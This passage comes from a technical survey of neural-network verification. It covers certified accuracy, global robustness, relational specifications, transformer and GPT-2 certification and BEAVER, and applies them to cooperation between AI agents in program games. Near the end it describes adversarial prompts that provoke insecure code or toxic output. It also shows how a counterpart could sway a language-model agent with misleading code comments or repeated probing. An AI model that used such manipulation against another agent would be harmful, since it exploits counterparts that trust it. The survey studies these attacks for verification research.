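where w is between 0 and 1. The true worst error lies between these two quantities. An attack may miss the worst image, while interval bounds may allow for errors that no image causes. A larger w makes the network easier to verify, but usually costs accuracy on ordinary images.

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ε is the largest change allowed to each value in the image.

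| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

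The best network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%. On the other third or so of the test images, the network was wrong, was not robust, or was too hard to verify. Allowing changes four times as large lowers certified accuracy to about 35%, and ordinary accuracy also falls sharply. Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at this larger ε has stalled, with the oldest methods still about as good as the newest.

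Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. The timeouts matter most for the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. Its certified accuracy is lower than the standard network's, but if it is robust on every image that timed out, its robust accuracy is 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network. The verifier therefore can't determine which network is more robust.

The competition used 60 of these instances as a benchmark, including 18 that had timed out. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 27, found counterexamples for 11, and left 22 unsettled. Longer time limits often help less than expected. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds, total verification time for their CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy stayed the same.

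Published results may also overstate how well these methods work on new images, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated two of their experiments and chose the settings using separate images, every method did worse on the test images. The proofs for individual images remain valid, but the share of images with proofs is a less reliable guide to performance after deployment.

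Certified training could also help a developer whose agent needs a proof to get other agents to cooperate. But it makes a network easier to verify only near its training examples, which is not enough to prove that the network can't be exploited.

### Which results concern counterparts

Local robustness matters for systems that perceive the world. A car should not misread a traffic sign because of a slight change in the image, but the competition suggests that this can't be taken for granted. In a benchmark of 45 instances about traffic-sign classifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any instance. Local robustness would also help an agent that recognises its partners through a camera, by preventing slight sensor noise from turning cooperation into defection, though only if the agent's original decision was right.

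Several benchmarks go beyond local robustness. The drone benchmark tests whether a controller keeps bringing the drone closer to a stable state, as measured by a function that must keep decreasing. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 68 regions and refuted it for 12. Some of the database networks predict where a record is stored, and the proofs bound the error in that prediction. Another benchmark, cersyve, requires safety properties to hold for every state of a small control system. These guarantees about physical systems and software are useful, but the inputs don't describe another agent that chooses its behaviour.

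ACAS Xu comes closest to what program equilibrium would need, because its inputs describe another aircraft and its output is a response to that aircraft. A proof of property 3 covers every intruder in a certain position with a certain speed and heading, whoever built it. This has the same general form as a promise to treat all counterparts of some kind in a particular way.

The missing part is the condition that the counterpart cooperates. The network's five inputs describe where the intruder is and how it is moving, but not whether it will give way. Two intruders with the same position, heading and speed may do opposite things a second later, but the network must respond to both in the same way. The intruder doesn't read the network before it moves, so its behaviour isn't a response to the network's weights. Two benchmarks in the competition's smaller, extended track compare runs of ACAS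 Xu networks, but neither includes an intruder that reads the networks.

More inputs, such as source code, could describe the counterpart better, but they would make the proof harder. For trained networks with thousands of inputs, the competition's proofs cover little more than small changes to one known example.

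## Properties that cover all inputs or several networks

A specification is relational if it compares two or more runs, and with two runs it is also called a two-safety property. Conditional cooperation is relational because refuting it takes two computations, one in which a counterpart q reads N and cooperates, and one in which N reads q and defects. Neither move violates the property by itself, whereas a single altered image can refute local robustness. The relational property that verifiers handle best is global robustness, which compares two runs of the same network.

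### Requiring similar answers everywhere

Global robustness requires a network's scores to be close whenever two inputs are close. It concerns scores because no useful network can give the same answer to every pair of close inputs. Developers usually care more about the answers, though, so a 2024 paper by Athavale and others stated the property for answers and ignored inputs on which the network is unsure. It measures confidence with the softmax function, which divides e to the power of the winning score by the sum of the same quantity over all scores. For a confidence threshold τ, there are now two versions of the property:

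- Asymmetric: for every x and y that differ by at most ε in each input, if the network's confidence at x is above τ, it gives the same answer at y.
- Symmetric: the same, but only if the network's confidence is above τ at both x and y.

Athavale and colleagues introduced the symmetric version in 2026 because the asymmetric one rules out harmless cases. We can adapt their example to a network with one input x, whose score for cooperating is x and whose score for defecting is always 0. It cooperates when x is at least 0, and its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. With ε = 1.5, the asymmetric property fails because the network cooperates with more than 75% confidence at x = 1.11 but defects with 60% confidence at x = −0.39. The symmetric property still holds, since any two inputs at which the network makes opposite moves with more than 75% confidence are at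 least about 2.2 apart.

The symmetric version makes sense if someone can reject an unsure answer or pass it to a human, but an agent in a one-shot game has to move. If it defected whenever its confidence was below τ, its move would change abruptly at the threshold instead.

### Running two copies side by side

The product construction turns a statement about two runs of a network into a statement about one run of a larger network. It places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as a single network that reads both x and y. An ordinary verifier can then look for a pair of inputs that violates the property. But the combined network has twice as many ReLUs, which squares the number of possible combinations of their states. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, the number rises from about 10⁹⁰ to about 10¹⁸⁰.

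The 2024 paper used this construction with Marabou and handled networks of up to 15 ReLUs. Around the same time, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen verified global robustness for small image classifiers. According to *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen encoded the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

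Bounding the two copies separately also gives very loose results. For example, the small network from the explanation of CROWN outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. If each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. But CROWN bounds each copy's output between 0 and 2.5, so subtracting one range from the other only proves that the output changes by at most 2.5.

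### Following the difference through the network

A verifier can get much tighter bounds by following the difference between the two runs from layer to layer. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in the two inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The values going into the two ReLUs then differ by d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂, both between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the two outputs differ by at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

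Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe, a tool that does this with zonotopes. It keeps one zonotope for each run and a third, the differential zonotope, for the difference between them. It needs the third because each run gets its own error term at every unstable ReLU, and these terms don't cancel when we subtract one run from the other. In the small network, subtraction allows a difference of up to 1 even if both runs receive the same input, while the differential zonotope gives the correct answer, 0.

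For inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe works as follows.

1. It writes each pair of inputs as x = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₂, where e₀, e₁ and e₂ range from −1 to 1. The shared term moves both inputs across the range together, and the other two let them differ by up to 0.1. This covers exactly the permitted pairs. A simpler choice such as y = x + 0.1e₁ would let y run from −0.1 to 1.1 and could produce counterexamples outside the permitted range.
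2. At each linear layer, it multiplies the difference by the weights. The biases cancel.
3. At each ReLU, it uses the limits on the incoming difference to bound the outgoing one.
4. At the output, it takes every pair of different answers and uses linear programming to look for values at which one run gives the first answer and the other run gives the second, with the required confidence. If there are none for any pair, the property is proved.
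5. If the result is unclear, it splits the problem. Halving the range of the inputs would be unsound, because it would miss pairs such as x = 0.49 and y = 0.51. TwoSafe can instead halve the range of e₀, which gives two overlapping cases, with inputs from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1. Every permitted pair falls entirely within at least one of them.

The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version, with the time it took. The limit was two hours.

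| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| Particle classifier at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (112 min) | 0.6 (115 min) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

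The 2024 method succeeded only on the bar exam network. It timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples on the others.

The ACAS Xu result is weaker than it looks. It covers only encounters with a distant and much slower aircraft, about one five-thousandth of the input range. TwoSafe also found no encounter in that set where the network's confidence exceeds the threshold. If none exists, the property holds trivially and gives no information about how the network behaves.

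The proofs for the activity recognition network are more impressive. The network infers from 561 sensor measurements whether a person is walking, standing and so on, and the proofs cover every combination of values from −1 to 1. Dividing a 561-dimensional space into small boxes would be infeasible, but TwoSafe completed these proofs without any splits. The network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which probably helped.

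Such a proof is possible because the two runs are so similar. Confidence above 60% means that the winning score leads every other score by more than about 0.41. If changing each input by at most ε can never shift a lead by that much, the asymmetric property holds everywhere, and the verifier doesn't have to compute the network's output at any particular input. The symmetric property can fail only if the lead shifts by twice as much. This method doesn't work for conditional cooperation, which compares N's run on q with q's run on N. These may be entirely different programs with entirely different inputs, so there is no small difference to track.

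Global robustness doesn't replace conditional cooperation either. A network that confidently defects against everyone, or cooperates with everyone just as confidently, satisfies both versions of the property. Like local robustness, global robustness would mainly protect an agent against noise in its measurements of the counterpart.

### Splitting on differences

TwoSafe splits the inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* presents SABRE, an August 2026 method that splits on the difference between the two runs at a chosen neuron. In the small network, the difference going into the second ReLU is d₁ − d₂, between −0.2 and 0.2. A straight-line bound limits the difference coming out to ½(d₁ − d₂) + 0.1, so

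difference in output ≤ (d₁ + d₂) + ½(d₁ − d₂) + 0.1 = 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.1,

which is at most 0.3. Now split on whether d₁ is at least d₂. If it is, the second ReLU adds at most d₁ − d₂, and the total is at most 2d₁. Otherwise the second ReLU adds at most 0, and the total is at most d₁ + d₂. Both are at most 0.2, which is the true limit. The same split also proves the lower limit of −0.2. If we split instead on whether the ReLU is active in one of the two runs, only one of the limits improves, and the other stays 0.3 away from 0.

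SABRE first runs RaVeN, an older method that tracks differences without splitting, and splits only if RaVeN fails. The last two columns of the table show how many additional problems each kind of split solved.

| Networks | Problems | RaVeN alone | Splitting on single ReLUs | Splitting on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | +9 | +67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | +27 | +54 |
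| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | +8 | +27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 158 | 10 | +31 | +23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | +23 | +33 |
| **Total** | **817** | **115** | **+98** | **+204** |

SABRE solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. It did worse than ordinary splitting on the CIFAR-10 network, mainly at the smallest ε, where the differences are already narrow and splitting them gains little. It is also incomplete, because even when the sign of a difference is known, the ReLU may pass on all, part or none of it, so splitting on every difference still doesn't make the calculation exact.

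These networks are larger than TwoSafe's, with up to 9,518 neurons. Although called global, the proofs for images cover only pairs in which both images lie within 2/256 to 12/256 of one chosen image in every pixel. Only the ACAS Xu problems cover wide ranges of inputs.

### Networks made of logic gates

Another option is to choose a kind of network whose copies take little compute to compare. Kresse and colleagues studied networks whose units are logic gates, such as NAND and XOR, instead of weighted sums with ReLUs. Every value in such a network is true or false, so two copies and the condition that relates their inputs form one logical formula. A SAT solver, which decides whether any assignment of true and false values makes a formula true, can then determine exactly whether the property holds.

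Kresse and colleagues used this to check fairness. If two people differ only in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity, and the network's confidence about one of them reaches a set threshold, it must give both the same answer. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and took 7 to 16 attributes as input, such as those in a credit application. For gender and ethnicity, the solver found the lowest threshold at which each network is fair, and did so within eight hours for all but the credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. They also confirmed that some input reaches each threshold, so these results are not trivially true.

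A developer of a game-playing agent could use the same kind of specification to rule out CliqueBot's main fault, by requiring the agent to make the same move against any two programs that differ only in formatting or variable names. An agent that met this requirement could still be exploited.

### Specifications that name several networks

Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard specification language, had no way to refer to two networks. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a VNN-LIB file never named the network. It listed conditions on inputs and outputs, and the verifier applied them to whichever network came in a separate file. VNN-LIB was also verbose, taking a couple of thousand lines to specify local robustness on an image of a digit, which can be defined in one line.

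Developers worked around this by building the rest of the problem into the network file. A power grid benchmark, for example, has extra layers that calculate how far the network's output violates the laws of electricity. Relational properties were also possible. The database and video-streaming benchmark includes monotonicity specifications, which require the network to give a larger output for the larger of two inputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved every instance in that benchmark.

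A single specification in VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can refer to several networks or several runs of one network. Ladner and colleagues report that the language also has a formal grammar and allows conditions that combine variables, including nonlinear conditions. Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and the tools could read most of them. Two benchmarks in the extended track, isomorphic ACAS Xu and monotonic ACAS Xu, use the language to compare runs of collision avoidance networks.

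With this language, someone could write a specification that looks a lot like conditional cooperation. Suppose aircraft A and B carry networks N_A and N_B:

for every encounter, if N_B gives way, then N_A gives way.

The two networks receive inputs that describe the same encounter from each aircraft's position. The distance is the same in both inputs, the two speeds are swapped, and B's angles can be calculated from A's by addition and subtraction. Unlike the original ACAS Xu properties, this condition is about another agent's behaviour.

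But this specification is narrower than conditional cooperation, which applies to every counterpart, because it covers every encounter with only one. If B's developer retrains N_B, the proof no longer applies. N_A also doesn't read N_B, so the property can hold only if the two networks happen to be compatible.

To cover every N_B of a given size, a verifier would have to treat N_B's weights as unknowns. Each layer would then multiply unknown weights by unknown values, so the result would not be linear even with the state of every ReLU fixed. The methods that made verification practical rely on the result being linear once those states are fixed.

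### Every state of a small system

A proof about a single step can sometimes guarantee what happens over any number of steps. The cersyve benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, applies this idea to nine control tasks whose states consist of two to six numbers. Each task has a network that controls the system and a second network, the safety certificate, that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things for every state in a bounded region:

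1. Constraint satisfaction: every state marked as safe obeys the safety limits.
2. Forward invariance: if a state is marked as safe, so is the state that follows it.

If the system starts in a state marked as safe, the second property keeps it in such states for any number of steps, and the first ensures that those states are actually safe. Forward invariance is also relational, because it compares the certificate's outputs on two successive states.

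The same reasoning would suit a repeated game. One could define the set of situations in which both players have cooperated so far, and prove that two particular agents never leave it. In cersyve, however, known equations determine the next state, while in a game it also depends on the other player's move. A proof of forward invariance would therefore cover only counterparts whose behaviour is already specified.

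### Many decisions in a row

Without a certificate, a verifier has to follow the system step by step. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output for all of them, calculates which states could come next, and repeats. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such tasks. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove some of the tasks.

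| Task | Decisions in a row | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance from a car | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
| Docking a spacecraft | 40 | not proved | no result | not proved |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 227 s, for fewer starting states | not proved | no result |
| Driving around an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
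| Driving around an obstacle, robust training | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |

Sasaki and colleagues note that the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and that verifiers can handle much larger networks in isolation. The difficulty comes from repetition, because each step starts from a set that is already slightly too large and enlarges it further. In the docking task, simulations stay within the limits, but the set that CORA calculates grows until it is useless. For the pole, which requires a decision every 0.02 seconds, CORA succeeded only when each of the four starting values was limited to 40% of its original range, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting states. The tools settled essentially the same instances in 2026 as in 2025.

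On the obstacle task, CORA took about 180 times as long for the ordinarily trained network as for one trained to account for whole sets of states.

Two of the tasks involve another vehicle. In the first, the car in front brakes at a fixed rate and the network has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does. In the second, a version of the aircraft problem called VerticalCAS, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend while another aircraft approaches in level flight. In both tasks, the other vehicle follows a preset course regardless of what the network does.

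VerticalCAS includes one free agent, the pilot, who can often choose among three accelerations that comply with the advice. The original specification requires safety for every choice at each of ten steps, which allows up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. The tools check a simpler version in which the pilot follows a rule fixed in advance. When the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove it safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but find a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the two aircraft closer together. So the guarantee depends on how the pilot behaves, even with only three options at each step. In a repeated game, the other player could choose its moves after studying the network's weights.

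## Guarantees for language models

Language models are the agents most likely to bargain with each other. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. One such computation is called a forward pass. To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The program repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are neural networks that rely on an operation called attention.

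### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. From each vector it computes three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position n is a weighted average of the values so far. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write it for a single layer as

hₙ = (e^(qₙ·k₁) v₁ + … + e^(qₙ·kₙ) vₙ) / (e^(qₙ·k₁) + … + e^(qₙ·kₙ)).

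The dot product qₙ·kᵢ measures how well a key matches the query, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.

A ReLU network multiplies only by fixed weights, whereas both factors in an attention dot product depend on the input. If x and y range from −1 to 1, their product xy equals 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a linear upper bound must be at least 1 at both points. It must therefore be at least 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), where the true product is 0. Splitting a ReLU's input range at 0 gives two exactly linear cases, but splitting the ranges of x and y at 0 gives four cases that are still nonlinear and only reduces the error at the centre of each to 0.25. More splits shrink the error further but never remove it, so branch and bound is no longer guaranteed to reach an exact answer.

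Softmax adds a second problem, because a verifier that bounds the attention weights separately does not use the fact that they add up to 1. Suppose attention covers two positions whose scores each lie between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 1, their weighted average is exactly 1, but the verifier can only conclude that it lies between 0.24 and 1.76.

In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues handle the dot products with two kinds of adjustable linear bounds, much as alpha-CROWN adjusts its slopes for ReLUs. But *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

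Edits to text can also change its length. Inserting one word moves every later word to a new position, whereas altering an image's 784 pixels leaves each one in place. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, note that most methods for certifying text models covered only changes that preserve length, such as replacing a word with a synonym.

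*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a transformer produce a given kind of output. A verifier tries to answer the same question when it looks for a counterexample. The paper concentrates on encoders, which read text but do not generate it. It sets aside models that both read and generate text because almost all such questions about them are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in general.

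Undecidability requires texts of unlimited length or numbers of unlimited precision. A deployed model has neither, so in principle a verifier could try every prompt. But the 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that can only run the model, without using its internal structure, may have to try essentially all of them.

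### What verifiers have certified

The 2026 verification competition included two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch like a token. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. One has two layers and works on 4 patches, and the other has three layers and 16 patches. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. The task was to prove local robustness when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255. The competition also included image generators of up to 68 million parameters, some built with vision transformers, but only five input numbers varied.

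The competition's safeNLP benchmark tests verifiers on two sentence classifiers, not on a language model. One classifier detects whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is a robot, a question that European law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other deals with medical queries. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. Each classifier has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters.

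To build a specification, the designers altered a sentence by changing characters and words and by having another language model rephrase it. They converted each version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof covers every point in the box, but not a new paraphrase that falls outside it. The proof also assumes that the language model in front of the classifier computes the 30 numbers as it did for the examples. Some of the many counterexamples that alpha-beta-CROWN found in this benchmark may not correspond to any sentence.

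Several groups worked on verifying GPT-2 itself in 2026. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all 12 layers of the smallest, 124-million-parameter version. It tests whether the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change very slightly. With changes of at most 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 sample texts. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 had certified 54% of the texts, but two of those certificates were wrong, and raising the factor to 2 eliminated the known errors. Choosing the factor this way does not make the verifier sound, though it may well be adequate in practice.

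Other work on GPT-2 covers smaller parts of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA to follow zonotopes through one block of layers at a time, which takes about 1.4 minutes per block for each text. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) certifies single attention heads, but its bounds are accurate only for changes smaller than about 0.4% of the length of a token's vector. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen released ZonoGPT, a step towards an abstract domain (a way of representing sets of values, as zonotopes do) for large GPT models.

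These regions are tiny compared with the distance between word vectors. Replacing "cooperate" with "defect" changes a token's vector by far more than 0.4%, so a certified region will usually contain only the text it started from. For a game, such a proof adds little to what we would learn by running the model once on that text.

### BEAVER: one prompt, all responses

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, fix the prompt and ask how likely the model is to give an acceptable response. This makes much larger models manageable:

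| Networks | Parameters | What may vary in the input |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifiers | about 4,000 | 30 numbers, within a box around one sentence's paraphrases |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Every pixel of one photograph, by up to 1/255 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | The numbers that represent one text, by up to 0.002 |
| Models checked with BEAVER | 4 to 70 billion | Nothing |

BEAVER needs a deterministic test that passes or fails each complete response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER aims to bound P, the total probability of all responses that pass.

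BEAVER stores what it has explored in a token trie, a tree that starts from the empty response. Each branch adds one token, so every point in the tree is the beginning of a response or a complete one. The tips of the tree form the frontier. Each tip is either a complete response that passes, a complete response that fails, or unresolved. The procedure is:

1. Start with the empty response as the only tip. It is unresolved and has probability 1.
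2. Pick the most probable unresolved tip.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once and add a new tip for each possible next token. If it is complete, run the test on it and record the result.
4. The lower bound on P is the total probability of the tips that pass. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the tips that fail.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no unresolved tip has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or until the budget of forward passes runs out.

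Suppose a model must announce its move, and the test passes any response that commits to cooperating. The model's first token is "Cooperate" with probability 0.7, "Defect" with probability 0.2 and "Maybe" with probability 0.1. After "Cooperate", it stops with probability 0.9 and otherwise continues with "unless". After "Defect", it always stops.

| Forward pass | Expanded | What BEAVER learns | Lower bound | Upper bound |
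|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The empty response | Three possible beginnings | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Cooperate" | The full response "Cooperate" has probability 0.63 and passes | 0.63 | 1 |
| 3 | "Defect" | The full response "Defect" has probability 0.2 and fails | 0.63 | 0.8 |

The gap of 0.17 is the combined probability of the two unresolved beginnings, "Maybe" and "Cooperate unless". With a tolerance of 0.1, BEAVER stops here. The bounds are sound after every step, because the lower bound treats everything unresolved as failing and the upper bound treats it as passing.

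BEAVER does branch and bound over responses instead of inputs. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one beginning per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER, because any such method has to expand every beginning whose probability exceeds the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, it expands fewer than 1,000 beginnings of each length, since the probabilities of all beginnings of the same length add up to at most 1.

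BEAVER uses only the model's next-token probabilities and doesn't bound anything inside the network. Therefore, scaling up to a model with 70 billion parameters makes each pass slower but doesn't loosen the bounds.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with instructions designed to provoke a bad response. They called a prompt safe if they could prove that the model passes the test with probability at least 0.9, risky if they could prove that the probability is below 0.9, and open if they could prove neither. The table shows results for two of the tasks, with responses of up to 32 tokens.

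| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. A baseline method drew responses at random and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. This method is also sound, but it wastes computation whenever it draws the same response again. On the toxicity prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, it proved 34 prompts risky with an average of 2,328 passes, while BEAVER proved 279 risky with an average of 511.

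BEAVER was better at proving risk than safety, but a player who wants to rely on a counterpart needs proof of safety. For each model, it proved at most 59 of the 300 code prompts safe and left at least 120 undecided. BEAVER only has to find failing responses with a total probability above 0.1 to call a prompt risky, but to call it safe, it has to find passing responses with a total probability of at least 0.9, which is difficult when a model can phrase an acceptable answer in thousands of ways.

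The guarantee is also only as good as the test. For toxicity, the test is itself a neural network that scores each response, and a score of 0.5 or more is a failure. A test for whether a paragraph of negotiation amounts to cooperation would be at least as debatable as the toxicity test.

### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a specified distribution and run BEAVER on each. The share of risky prompts in the sample gives a confidence interval for the share in the whole distribution. In their privacy task, a prompt is risky if the model reveals an email address from a leaked collection with probability above 10%. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that task are risky for each of the five models. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27% for each model.

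A developer could certify an agent for a game in the same way. Suppose the developer draws 300 counterparts at random and none of them exploits the agent. If 1% of the distribution could exploit it, a sample of 300 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. Some agreements may tolerate that much uncertainty, but the calculation assumes that the next counterpart comes from the same distribution. In a program game, the other player chooses the counterpart, and could choose an exploiting program even if such programs make up a negligible share of the distribution.

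### Language models as policies

An agent often has to make a series of decisions, which model checking can handle by listing every state the system can reach and calculating the probability of reaching a bad one. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this method to small open models. The tool prompts the model with a description of the current state to get an action, adds every state that could follow to the list, and repeats this until no new states appear. A program called Storm then calculates the exact probability.

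In one of their tasks, an agent that often slips sideways has to cross a frozen lake of 4 by 4 squares without falling into a hole. Four of the five language models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained for the task. The fifth never fell in, so it met the safety requirement, but like a program that always defects, it did nothing useful. It could reach only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares, so it never got there.

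This method can cover every counterpart if the agent sees very little of them. Suppose a language model plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and its prompt contains only the two moves of the previous round. It can face only five situations: the first round and the four possible results of a round. Its responses to five prompts therefore determine how it plays against any counterpart, including ones nobody has written yet, whatever the model's size. If the prompt contains the last ten rounds, there are about 1.4 million situations, and checking them all takes a lot of computation but is possible. If the prompt contains the counterpart's program, there are as many situations as possible programs, which is too many to check.

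Model checking can also treat the text as the system, with each token as a step. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) does this for a specialised GPT-2 that turns the description of a part into a sequence of operations. It measures how much probability the model gives to unlikely sequences that tests of its usual output would miss, and checks whether the model's sequences obey the rules of the domain.

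Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the transformer into something easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states, and each token moves it between states with certain weights. Algorithms for comparing and checking such automata have existed for decades. The translation has two steps:

1. They rewrite one attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one by one and updates a small memory. For a given query, the memory only has to hold the running sum of the exponentials and the running average of the values. (Their formula divides by the sum once more at the end, which is a slip, since the running average is already the result.)
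2. They record the network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length, arrange the outputs in a table, and extract an automaton that approximates it.

They add a statistical test of whether a model's responses follow nearly the same distribution as an automaton's. So far the translation covers only one layer, and the table grows very quickly. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token prefixes. An automaton that closely matched an agent would be useful to give to the agent's counterpart, but nobody can yet build one this way for a full-sized model.

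### An agent that answers with one token

Suppose A's agent is a language model. Its prompt contains the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the code of B's program, and an instruction to answer with a single token, "cooperate" or "defect". One forward pass gives the exact probability of each answer, apart from rounding. If the model gives "cooperate" a probability of 0.97, A's agent cooperates with this counterpart 97% of the time. Anyone with the weights can check this. If B's agent is a similar model and also cooperates with probability 0.97, both cooperate with probability of about 0.94, as long as they draw their answers independently.

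This settles the first requirement for an equilibrium, that the two agents cooperate with each other, about as well as one could want for agents that choose at random. But it works only if a complete description of each agent fits into the other's prompt. A ten-line program fits, but another language model's weights don't, and a summary of the weights may not determine what that model will do.

The second requirement is that no program exploits the agent, and a result for one prompt does not establish anything about another. B can write a program that defects, run A's model on it, and check whether it answers "cooperate". If it doesn't, B can change the program and try again. Each attempt takes B one forward pass, whereas A would have to rule out exploitation by every program that fits into the prompt.

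Even a single counterpart program can be written in too many ways to verify each one. If a program has 20 variables and each could have any of 1,000 names, there are about 10⁶⁰ versions that behave identically. B can also add a comment that the program always cooperates, which doesn't change what the program does but may well affect the model's answer. A proof that covers tiny changes to the numbers that encode one version doesn't cover any of the others.

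An agent that reasons before it acts is harder still, even with one fixed prompt. The probability that it cooperates is then a sum over every chain of reasoning it might write:

P(cooperate) = sum over all chains c of P(c) × P(cooperate after c).

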